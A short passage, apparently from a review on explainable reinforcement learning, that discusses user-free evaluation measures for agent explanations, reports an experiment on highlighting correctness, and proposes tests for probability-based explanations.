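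Tests without people are cheaper, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) proposes several measures that do not depend on users. These measures can help developers study an agent, but a better score does not necessarily help anyone else. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, raising the correctness of the highlighting from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference to people's predictions.

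Gyevnar and Towers' list has no test designed for T-type explanations. Researchers could ask people to estimate how often an action will have each result, before and after they read the explanation. A more practical test would be to put a wrong probability in the agent's model and check whether the explanation helps someone who knows the environment find it.
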